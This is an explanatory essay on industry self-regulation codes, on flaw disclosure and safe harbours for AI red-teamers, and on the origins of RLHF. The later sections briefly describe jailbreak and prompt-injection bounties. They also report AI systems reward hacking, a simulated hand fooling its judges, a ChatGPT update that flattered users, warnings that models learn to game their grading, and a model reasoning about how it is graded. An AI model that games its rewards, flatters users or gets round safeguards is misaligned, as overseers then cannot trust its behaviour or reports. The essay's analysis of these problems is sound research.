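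In the ten-company example, suppose a company that spends the $10 million also gets a label worth $8 million, because customers, neighbours and regulators treat labelled companies better. Together with the $3 million from the industry's improved reputation, the company gains $11 million. Spending the money is therefore profitable even if no other company spends it. The incentive disappears if a company can get the label without spending the money. The label also loses value if every company has it, because it no longer distinguishes any of them.

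ISO 14001 seems to meet the basic conditions. Setting up the management system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per site, and an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated about $1 million for large sites. Audits can also expose violations that regulators might punish. The benefits included business with Ford, which was requiring its suppliers to get certified. One state regulator called ISO 14001 the "gold standard" of its kind, though he added that few regulators would give a certified site an automatic pass.

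### What certification did for compliance

Potoski and Prakash tested whether certified sites obeyed the law more often than uncertified ones. Their sample contained 3,709 sites regulated under the Clean Air Act, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each site spent in violation of air pollution rules.

Sites choose whether to seek certification, which makes it difficult to measure the standard's effect. Well-run sites may find certification easy to get, which would make the standard look more effective than it is, while sites in trouble with regulators may seek it to repair their reputations, which would bias the comparison the other way.

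The analysis uses two models in sequence. The first estimates how likely each site was to get certified, based on factors such as its size, its emissions, how often inspectors visited and whether it had broken the rules in 1995 and 1996. The second estimates how much time the site spent in violation in 2000 and 2001. It uses the first model's results to correct for unmeasured traits, such as good management, that might affect both certification and compliance.

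To separate the two decisions, the researchers used the amount a site emits, which they assumed affects whether it seeks certification but does not otherwise affect whether it breaks the rules. American clean air rules mostly specify equipment and reporting procedures, so a site can emit a lot and still comply. The results did not depend on this choice, but without it the method relies more heavily on assumptions about how the unmeasured traits are distributed.

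Certification reduced the time a site spent in violation by about 7 percentage points, or about 25 days a year, though the standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 4 to 52 days. In the study, certified sites were in violation an average of 11.4% of the time and other sites 12.5%, a gap of only about four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit therefore seems to come from adjusting for which sites sought certification and how they differed from the rest. Those adjustments are reasonable, but a reader who doubts them has reason to expect a smaller effect.

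Sites that sometimes broke the rules were the most likely to get certified, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better reputation. Sites that always or never broke them were the least likely. More frequent inspections also made certification more likely, so government enforcement may have led more sites to join.

Potoski and Prakash suggest that audits discourage deliberate cheating, while the management system prevents violations caused by ignorance of the rules. They did not test either explanation directly, and Responsible Care's record after 2005 gives reason to doubt that audits were decisive. The programmes' results are also hard to compare, because a site can comply with the law more often without polluting less. But in a later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski report that ISO 14001's members also pollute less on average.

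### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

The idea for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) came from outside the industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter recommended such a body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The industry then created and staffed it. CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* describes how companies gave INPO significant authority to supervise operations, accredit training and share lessons from past problems.

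Nuclear companies accepted this mainly because their leaders had come to believe that a disaster at one plant would seriously harm them all, as Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account. Chemical companies had the same worry after Bhopal, but the nuclear industry did much more about it.

INPO inspects every American nuclear plant about every two years. A government commission described the system after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when it covered 104 reactors at 66 sites run by 26 companies, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The inspection teams include experts from other power companies, who can recognise a poorly run control room and may take good ideas back to their own plants. About 13,000 experts had taken part when World Nuclear News published *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

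INPO gives each plant a confidential numerical grade and presents its findings to the company's chief executive in person. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that INPO also holds an annual conference with a closed session in which chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst. A chief executive whose plant ranks near the bottom has to sit with people whose businesses depend on that plant not having an accident. The chemical association also relied on embarrassment, but its members graded themselves.

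Companies face financial pressure as well as shame. James Ellis, a former INPO chief executive, lists insurance rates among the ways the system holds companies accountable. If a poor grade raises a plant's premiums, the company pays more every year, even though the public never learns the grade.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can shut a plant down. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase King and Lenox quote. They report that INPO had twice shown the agency its assessment of a plant, and that the agency ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Such disclosures are rare enough to preserve confidentiality in ordinary cases, but they give companies a strong reason to take INPO's private warnings seriously.

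Rees considered INPO a great success. The case is persuasive but hard to test, because there are no similar plants outside the system to compare with its members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common in industries with few companies, where nearly all tend to adopt a programme at once. The regulator was also making changes, and after the accident it set up a task force to suggest changes to basic plant safety policy, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. Some of the improvement attributed to INPO may therefore have come from tighter regulation.

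Other industries have admired INPO but found it hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the commission's co-chair, Bill Reilly, proposed a similar body for oil drilling, "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010). Ellis later gave a talk on why the nuclear model works and why others can't replicate it. King and Lenox point to one difference that is hard to reproduce. Regulation had reduced economic competition between nuclear companies, so they presumably had less to lose by helping each other.

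### What legal oversight adds

If a code works because a regulator backs it, what the regulator does matters. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They asked when companies that promise to police themselves do so, and when the promise leads to decoupling, in which practice stays largely the same.

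Sites were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep promises they had made without an explicit threat of punishment. Frequent inspection makes it likely that someone will notice a broken promise, and watching competitors too reassures a company that its rivals are not saving money by cheating. Threats can work differently, because a company that signs up under threat may care only about making the threat go away, and signing can be enough to do that.

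Sites with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. The same researchers had found a similar pattern in an EPA self-policing programme, in an earlier paper summarised by Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008). Sites that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the evidence for this was strong only among sites with clean records. Regulators also relaxed their scrutiny of those sites, which seems sensible if regulators can tell them from the rest.

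ISO 14001 is a partial counterexample. Potoski and Prakash found a slightly smaller benefit when they looked only at sites with perfect records, which suggests that certification helped past violators at least as much. But that difference was small compared with the uncertainty in their estimates. Short and Toffel's result is a better guide here because they set out to study which promises companies keep. They conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

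Well-intentioned companies may need that enforcement too. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, argues that most firms' voluntary compliance may ultimately depend on forcing free riders to comply. In the ten-company example, a company willing to contribute alongside nine others may stop once it sees two or three of them getting the same benefit without contributing.

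### When codes worked, and how AI differs

The evidence on the three codes varies in quality as well as in its conclusions.

| Code | Who checked | Result | Main doubt about the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | The companies themselves | No faster improvement than non-members, and possibly more pollution | Members may have differed from non-members in unmeasured ways |
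| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside certifiers | No detectable change in emissions or accidents | Studies could have missed a modest effect |
| ISO 14001 | Usually outside auditors | About 25 fewer days a year in violation | Most of the estimate depends on statistical adjustments |
| INPO | Experts from INPO and other companies | Widely credited with much safer plants | No similar plants outside the system |

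Outside checking seems to help only when a company has something to lose by failing. A company that failed under INPO could lose its peers' respect, cheap insurance and ultimately its permission to operate, while one that failed under ISO 14001 could lose a label that some customers required. Government inspectors also enforced laws alongside both codes, and Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would work if those laws were weaker. There are too few cases here to establish which of these conditions are essential, but there would be little reason to expect a code for AI to succeed if it lacked all of them.

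AI has even fewer leading companies than nuclear power. That should make free riding easier to spot, and a large lab may have enough at stake to adopt a safeguard even if others don't. Labs may also be hostages of each other, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict regulation on all of them. But labs compete much harder than nuclear companies did, so a lab that shares a safety lesson may give away a commercial advantage. The standards body that labs are planning will have a problem if it relies on reputation alone, because a label that every lab holds would do little to set any of them apart.

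AI also changes faster. Nuclear inspectors can return after two years and find the same reactor, whereas a lab may have replaced its best model several times. A detailed list of required practices would soon be out of date, while a vague one would last longer but encourage the sort of minimal compliance that Responsible Care allowed. Inspectors could instead assess how a lab makes decisions about each new model, although Responsible Care's certified management systems are a warning that good procedures don't guarantee good results.

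The hardest difference to overcome may be that harm from AI is difficult to measure. King and Lenox could add up pounds of toxic chemicals because the law required companies to report them, and they warned that their study would have been almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no equivalent inventory. Researchers disagree about which test results indicate danger, and there are no past cases to count of the worst outcomes that safety policies are meant to prevent. If labs adopted a code without agreeing to publish comparable records of incidents and tests, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it resembled INPO or the early Responsible Care program.

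## How companies came to accept flaw reports from independent researchers

Members of Responsible Care at first graded themselves. Software companies could not keep such checks to themselves, because anyone with a copy of a program could look for security flaws, the mistakes that let an attacker steal data or take over a machine. Over roughly 25 years, the large vendors went from threatening people who looked for flaws to paying them. AI labs adopted this arrangement almost unchanged for security flaws, but have been much slower to extend it to other harmful behaviour, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to self-harm.

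### From threats to rewards

In the early 1990s, someone who found a software flaw could report it to the vendor or to the CERT Coordination Center, a US government-funded clearing house at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT usually kept quiet until the vendor had a fix, so a vendor could ignore a report for months with few consequences. Some researchers responded by publishing everything they knew, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993. This practice, called full disclosure, warned customers and embarrassed vendors, but it also helped attackers.

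Vendors could still dismiss a published flaw as theoretical. L0pht, a group of hackers in Boston, took "making the theoretical practical" as its slogan. A program that broke into the vendor's product proved the flaw was real, which gave outsiders credibility whether they were professors or anonymous teenagers.

In September 1995 Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, two graduate students at Berkeley, showed that they could break the encryption in Netscape's web browser. About three weeks later, Netscape offered cash for reports of serious security flaws in the test version of its next browser. This was one of the first bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report flaws. The students' success probably encouraged the offer, though Netscape also had a new product to test.

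Most vendors did not follow for over a decade, and some companies responded to researchers with legal threats or court action. In 2001 the recording industry warned Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, that he risked a lawsuit if he presented a paper on defeating its copy protection. He withdrew the paper but presented it later that year. In 2005 Cisco went to court after Michael Lynn demonstrated an attack on its routers at a conference.

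Microsoft reversed its position more completely than most companies. In October 2001 one of its security managers published an essay condemning full disclosure as "information anarchy". But two worms, Code Red and Nimda, had just spread through Microsoft's products, and in January 2002 Bill Gates told staff to put security ahead of new features. By 2010 the company had endorsed coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, the vendor fixes it and the two agree when to publish. It began paying bounties in 2013, with up to $100,000 for new ways around Windows' defences. Pressure from rivals may have contributed, since Google had been paying bounties since 2010, but Microsoft had already learned from the worms how much damage neglecting security could do.

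Coordinated disclosure does not set how long a vendor may take to fix a flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, began in 2014 by giving vendors 90 days before it published a flaw, whether or not a fix existed. That winter it published a Windows flaw days before Microsoft's planned fix. Microsoft objected, and Google added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a fix on the way. AI may shorten these deadlines. According to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*, Anthropic will cut its own limit from 90 days to 30 in January 2027 for severe flaws that Claude finds in other companies' software.

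Formal rules mostly arrived after the large vendors had begun accepting outside reports. ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard published in 2014, describes how vendors should receive reports and announce fixes, so each company doesn't have to invent its own procedure. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy defines good faith as testing to find or fix a flaw, taking care to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security. It does not stop companies from suing researchers.

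### Whether publicity made vendors faster

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested the claim that disclosure makes vendors act. They combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a security website, to model how long vendors took to release patches. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. For instance, if a vendor had a 1% chance of patching on any given day, raising that chance to 2.5% would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40.

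Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than those that kept their code secret. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed, which suggests that a respected intermediary prompted faster responses than publicity alone.

Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering, plotted how long public and private flaws survived, and the curves went against the popular belief that publicity hurries vendors. One plausible reason is that researchers report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix dangerous flaws first, which would make private reporting look more effective than it is. Arora and colleagues took severity into account, so their estimate deserves more weight than the raw curves, though it doesn't come from a randomized experiment.

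Publishing a working attack goes further than announcing that a flaw exists. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Releasing attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies fix the problem more urgently. Together, the two studies support the industry's compromise, in which the finder proves the flaw to the vendor privately but can still threaten to publish it.

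### The proposal for an AI safe harbour

Labs adopted the security half of this system early. OpenAI opened a security bounty in April 2023 and had rewarded reports of 409 flaws by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In July 2023 several labs also promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

Researchers who tested models for other dangers had much less protection. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, and the company's terms usually forbid that. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours, which are promises not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith, but these originally covered only security research. Anthropic and Meta also reserved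 the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. Cohere had no safe harbour but allowed adversarial testing if the tester reported the results. Google, Inflection and Midjourney offered nothing comparable.

Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and one of their co-authors, after he showed that its image generator could produce near-copies of existing works. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process. Losing an account can also end a researcher's other projects, which often need the same model.

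The evidence that such rules deter research is weaker. It comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do this work, so it can't show how many others stayed away. The paper gives no example of a lab suing a safety researcher. The closest case it cites is OpenAI's argument in court that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence for a copyright lawsuit. But a researcher without a legal department may reasonably avoid even a small risk of legal action.

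The proposed remedy has a legal part and a technical part. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and would waive any terms that forbid their tests. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. A court, not only the company, could later judge whether they had done so. The promise could not protect anyone from criminal charges, and producing some kinds of content is a crime whatever the reason.

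The technical safe harbour deals with suspended accounts. Longpre and colleagues sketch a version in which researchers register their institution, account and planned topics before they start. If the company's filters flag an account, staff check whether its activity matches the registered plan. If they suspend the account anyway, the researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who answers within about 30 days. This version would help university staff more than unaffiliated researchers, because the company also checks whether the account belongs to a recognised research institution.

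More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking companies to make these promises. OpenAI had already extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" in late January, after reading an early draft of the paper. The evidence that outsiders caused this change is unusually good, because the change came between the draft and publication and closely matched what the draft asked for. But the account comes from Longpre and colleagues, who have a reason to claim credit. They also thought the new wording still left the scope unclear, and OpenAI didn't reply when they emailed to ask how its usage policy treated research.

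The other companies did not follow quickly. In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford HAI policy brief based on the same review, described progress on the White House promise as uneven.

### Standard reports and a coordination centre

A safe harbour protects the person who finds a flaw, but it doesn't inform everyone who needs to fix it. Many AI flaws are transferable, meaning a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposed a fuller system. Its 34 authors came from 24 organisations, and some worked at Google, Microsoft and the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd, so the proposal came partly from inside the industry.

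*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, describes how such reporting would work. The finder would fill in a standard form that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the report should also include statistics on how often the bad output appears. The company would receive reports through an official channel that allows anonymity, and would offer bounties for safety problems as well as security flaws.

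The most novel part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would do for AI roughly what CERT did for software. It would send each report to the affected developers, to companies that build products on their models and, where appropriate, to government agencies. It would also set a date for telling the public, which it could push back for sensitive flaws that need more time to fix. The paper also urged governments to favour independently tested systems when they buy AI, according to Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for similar protections on social media.

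### What labs have adopted

By late 2026 the largest labs had channels for reporting security flaws, and some paid for reports of selected safety problems. Legal protection for researchers remained less consistent. The table gives dates for company policies that may have changed since.

| Company | Security flaws | Other harmful behaviour | Legal protection for testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public bounty since 2023 | Public bounty since March 2026; private bounty for biology | Covers security and, since 2024, academic safety research |
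| Anthropic | Disclosure policy | Bounties for jailbreaks since 2024, at first by invitation | Security research only (2024) |
| Google | Bounty for AI products | Feedback inside products; no bounty for jailbreaks (2025) | None found for AI research (2024) |
| Meta | Bounty that covers some leaks of training data | Feedback form for its Llama models | Security research only (2024) |

OpenAI has publicly gone furthest in accepting flaw reports from outside researchers. Its safety bounty, announced in March (OpenAI, 2026), accepts problems that do not count as security flaws, such as prompt injection, in which text from an attacker hijacks a user's AI agent. The bounty excludes ordinary jailbreaks, and OpenAI will not pay for getting a model to be rude or to repeat what a search engine would find. It may pay for other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix.

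Private programmes do pay for some jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. To win it, a researcher must find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the model's safeguards across a set of dangerous questions. Anthropic has offered rewards for universal jailbreaks since August 2024, before OpenAI's public safety bounty, so its example could have influenced the later programmes as much as the 2025 paper did.

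Contracts still restrict much of this work. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. All five banned abuse of their platforms, often including attempts to bypass safeguards. The terms varied so much, and were so vague in places, that researchers had to guess what the companies would allow.

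In January 2026, HackerOne published standard safe harbour wording for AI research, including safety research, to make protection easier for companies to adopt. A company that accepts it can display a banner on its HackerOne profile. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no lab that had signed up, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over outside testing. Anthropic's disclosure policy, for instance, covered testing done solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and Anthropic asked researchers to coordinate with it on when to publish.

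Labs can go further without waiting for a law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that they can publish testing permissions and promise not to retaliate against researchers. Yet *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) still presented a safe harbour as one option to negotiate in an evaluation contract. Such a contract term can protect an evaluator whom the lab has invited, but not someone testing the public product independently.

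The law has done more to protect independent researchers in Europe than in the United States. The EU's 2025 code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with its AI Act, asks signatories not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. In the United States, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress had encouraged bounties and protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of the ten newer state proposals included a safe harbour for people who use AI in security research.

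### Reasons for caution

Labs have some good reasons to hesitate. A criminal trying to get past a model's safeguards sends much the same prompts as a researcher, and could claim to be doing research after getting caught. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on obeying the disclosure rules, so malicious users would gain nothing. This argument works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a court can examine someone's conduct afterwards, whereas a lab that waits to suspend a suspicious account may already have given dangerous help. Registering research in advance reduces this problem, but someone has to review the applications.

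Reports also cost money to check, and AI has made them much easier to write. GitHub, which hosts software code, split its bug bounty into public and private programmes in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Safety reports could be even harder to sort, because staff can't always run code to tell whether a model's answer was harmful.

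Labs also worry about trade secrets and users' private data, and some dangerous results should stay secret even after a company knows about them. Less admirably, companies may want to avoid bad publicity. Stanford HAI attributes their reluctance to fear of exposing flaws in their products. A policy that lets the company decide who counts as a good-faith researcher serves all these motives equally well, so it's impossible to tell from the wording which matters most.

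### Why security moved faster than safety

A security researcher can usually prove that a flaw exists by triggering it. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI pays extra for high-quality reports, and that it values a reliable demonstration because it isolates the bug, shows when an attacker could use it and makes its impact clear. Such a demonstration persuades the company that the flaw is real and helps its engineers fix it.

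Most safety flaws are less clear-cut. Suppose a researcher shows that a chatbot flatters a user about a bad business plan. The company could reply that the answer was kind, that the model rarely gives it, or that making the model blunter would annoy other users. The transcript proves that the model gave the answer once, but the dispute is about how often it does so and how much harm results. Even if everyone agrees that the behaviour is bad, the only remedy may be to retrain the model, which might not fix the problem.

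Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the nonprofit evaluator published in August 2026, makes nearly the same distinction. It treats a problem as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to cause harm, and a specific fix is feasible. Universal jailbreaks can qualify. Transluce generally tells the developer about such vulnerabilities first and publishes within 60 days. For flattery, manipulation and most other behaviour, it decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. If no fix is likely soon, secrecy may only keep customers from choosing a safer product. Transluce may also withhold advance notice from companies that offer no safe harbour, which gives them a small reason to adopt one.

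Security flaws are easier to prove than safety flaws, but labs also had other reasons to favour reports of them. Labs already had security engineers and could hire existing bounty platforms, so paying for these reports fitted their routines. A break-in also hurts the company directly, whereas a user or a stranger may bear most of the harm from bad advice.

The biology bounties help to separate these explanations. A universal jailbreak is a safety problem, and much of the harm would fall on people outside the company, yet OpenAI pays researchers who find one. It sets the challenge in advance, so a method either beats it or doesn't. Labs' own safety policies also single out biology as a danger, which may be why they were willing to write such a test. Still, researchers who study flattery or manipulation might get further if they persuaded a lab to agree on what would count as a failure before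 they ran the experiment.

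## Two training methods: learning from human feedback and inoculation prompting

Besides reporting flaws in trained models, outsiders have changed how labs train them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to give answers that people prefer. It grew out of academic research and one graduate student's blog, and became the standard way to turn a language model into a chatbot. In inoculation prompting, a much newer method, developers ask the model for bad behaviour during training so that it is less likely to behave that way afterwards. Anthropic uses this method, but started several months before outside researchers published papers on it.

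### Where RLHF came from

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, strengthening whatever behaviour earns a high score, called the reward. Writing the scoring rule is easy for chess, where it can reward winning, but nobody knows how to write one for a good summary or an honest answer. A flawed rule can also lead to reward hacking, in which the system scores well without doing the task as intended.

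One solution is to let people score the system's attempts. In 2009 Brad Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas, described a system called TAMER that learned to play Tetris from a person who watched and signalled approval or disapproval. By 2012 research groups in France and at Oregon State University had trained systems from comparisons, in which a person chooses the better of two attempts. Comparing is usually easier than giving a score, especially for someone who couldn't do the task themselves.

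Paul Christiano came to the idea from concern about advanced AI. In 2014, as a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, he proposed "approval-directed agents" on his blog. Such a system would take whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after thinking it over. Christiano had no position at an AI company, but he had co-written a prize-winning paper on algorithms, which made him easier to take seriously than most bloggers. In 2016 he also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with a group that included Dario Amodei, then at Google, and John Schulman of OpenAI. Amodei moved to OpenAI that year and Christiano soon followed, so the company was hiring someone its researchers had already worked with.

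In June 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one closer to the behaviour they wanted. From about 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip without anyone writing a scoring rule for it. The method worked well on some Atari games and much less well on others.

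OpenAI's announcement also described a failure in which a simulated robot hand, meant to grasp an object, moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. The human judges rewarded this because it looked like a successful grasp.

OpenAI then tried the method on text. Its first summarising models, in 2019, mostly copied sentences from the original, partly because the people judging the summaries could quickly see that copied sentences were accurate. The company worked more closely with its judges on a second attempt in 2020. People preferred summaries from the new model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to those from a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

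### How the method works

The version that most influenced later products was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). It started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. A model trained only this way may not follow instructions. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 wrote a list of similar requests, because on the internet one such request often follows another.

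First, OpenAI had about 40 contractors write good answers to a range of prompts, and trained GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts with example answers. This further training on examples to imitate is called supervised fine-tuning.

Next, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking uses contractors' time efficiently, because a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. OpenAI used these pairs to train a second model, called the reward model, to score each answer. If *d* is answer A's score minus answer B's, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a 2-point lead gives about 88%. If the person preferred B, training reduces *d*.

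Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts while the reward model scored the answers in place of a person, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process tends to find odd text that the reward model overrates. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first step. The quantity to maximise is roughly

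*r* − β ln(*p* / *p*₀)

where *r* is the reward model's score, *p* is the probability that the model now gives the answer, *p*₀ is the probability before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.5. An answer that scores 3 but has become eight times as likely is worth about 1.96 after the penalty. One that scores 2.5 and has become only twice as likely is worth about 2.15, so it wins despite its lower score.

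### Why OpenAI had reason to use it

People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine running at a million billion calculations a second. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, which together come to about 1.8% of the pretraining figure. That leaves out the contractors' pay and the computing for the reward model and earlier experiments, but a company that had already paid for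 GPT-3 could make it far more useful for a small additional cost.

The safety results were less impressive. The method mainly made InstructGPT better at doing what it was asked. It wrote fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but more toxic ones when told to be toxic. It showed little improvement on tests of social bias.

OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for its paying developers in January 2022. It used almost the same method to train ChatGPT on conversations, and released it that November. ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history.

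### Hiring as the route in

Christiano's case shows how hiring a researcher can help develop an outside idea. At OpenAI he had engineers, paid judges and models that he couldn't have used from Berkeley. He could also keep working on RLHF for several years while it produced backflips and mediocre summaries but no product. He left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later helped shape frontier safety policies. By then others at OpenAI knew how to use RLHF, so the work continued without him.

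The method also spread as its inventors changed jobs. Amodei and Tom Brown, who had also worked on the 2017 paper, left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, which in April 2022 published work on its own assistant trained with human feedback. Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind, moved to OpenAI in 2021 and to Anthropic in 2024. This movement of staff is close to what DiMaggio and Powell called normative pressure.

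Rivals' success probably mattered more for companies that adopted the method later. Anthropic and DeepMind had both built assistants with RLHF before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't have given them the idea. Meta released its first Llama chat models with RLHF in July 2023, when any company could see how popular such products were. No law required any of these companies to use RLHF. It remains in use alongside newer methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists both human feedback and feedback from AI models among the model's training techniques.

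The link between Christiano's blog and OpenAI's practice is unusually clear, because he wrote the 2014 proposal and led the 2017 paper. It is harder to judge how much difference he made, because academics had already trained systems from comparisons and DeepMind had researchers interested in the same problem. OpenAI might well have adopted something similar without him, though perhaps later.

### Safety method or product improvement

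Some people who worry about advanced AI think RLHF did more to make AI commercially successful than to make it safe. In their view, it turned an awkward text predictor into ChatGPT, which helped attract money and competition and left less time to solve harder safety problems.

Christiano replied in January 2023 with *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that researchers needed to get this simple method working before they could study harder cases, such as training a model on tasks that people can't judge unaided. He also thought the method had done little to speed up AI overall, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and companies would soon have tried human feedback anyway. He suggested that holding it back might have been dangerous, since people would have underestimated what the models could do and then faced a more sudden change when they found out.

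Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, one of the forums where the essay appeared, found this hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's success, because he saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano answered that OpenAI already had a similar model trained without reinforcement learning, and that the gap between that model and the RLHF version was modest. He thought ChatGPT's conversational design and how easily anyone could try it mattered more.

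Christiano has the stronger argument on the narrow technical question of whether RLHF was essential, because InstructGPT's first step, imitation, already produced a large improvement over GPT-3. But his critics could still be right that RLHF mattered, since even a somewhat more pleasant and reliable product could have attracted much more investment. Nobody can test what would have happened in 2022 without RLHF. Christiano's argument that others would have done the same work anyway also reduces the credit he can claim for any safety benefit.

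The method's value for safety depends partly on whether human approval is a reliable guide to good behaviour. Casper, Davies and colleagues reviewed the method's weaknesses in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). People make mistakes, especially on work they can't easily check. The reward model copies their judgements imperfectly, and the AI then learns to exploit the errors. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

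Christiano now fears a much worse version of this problem. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is consistent with his 2023 defence, which presented RLHF as a first step that would not be enough for more capable systems. Much of today's training also uses automatic graders, such as tests that check whether code runs, so his warning applies to more than human feedback.

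Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 provides some evidence of what he described. It reported that the model tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. The effects on its behaviour appeared modest, but Anthropic considered the trend worth watching.

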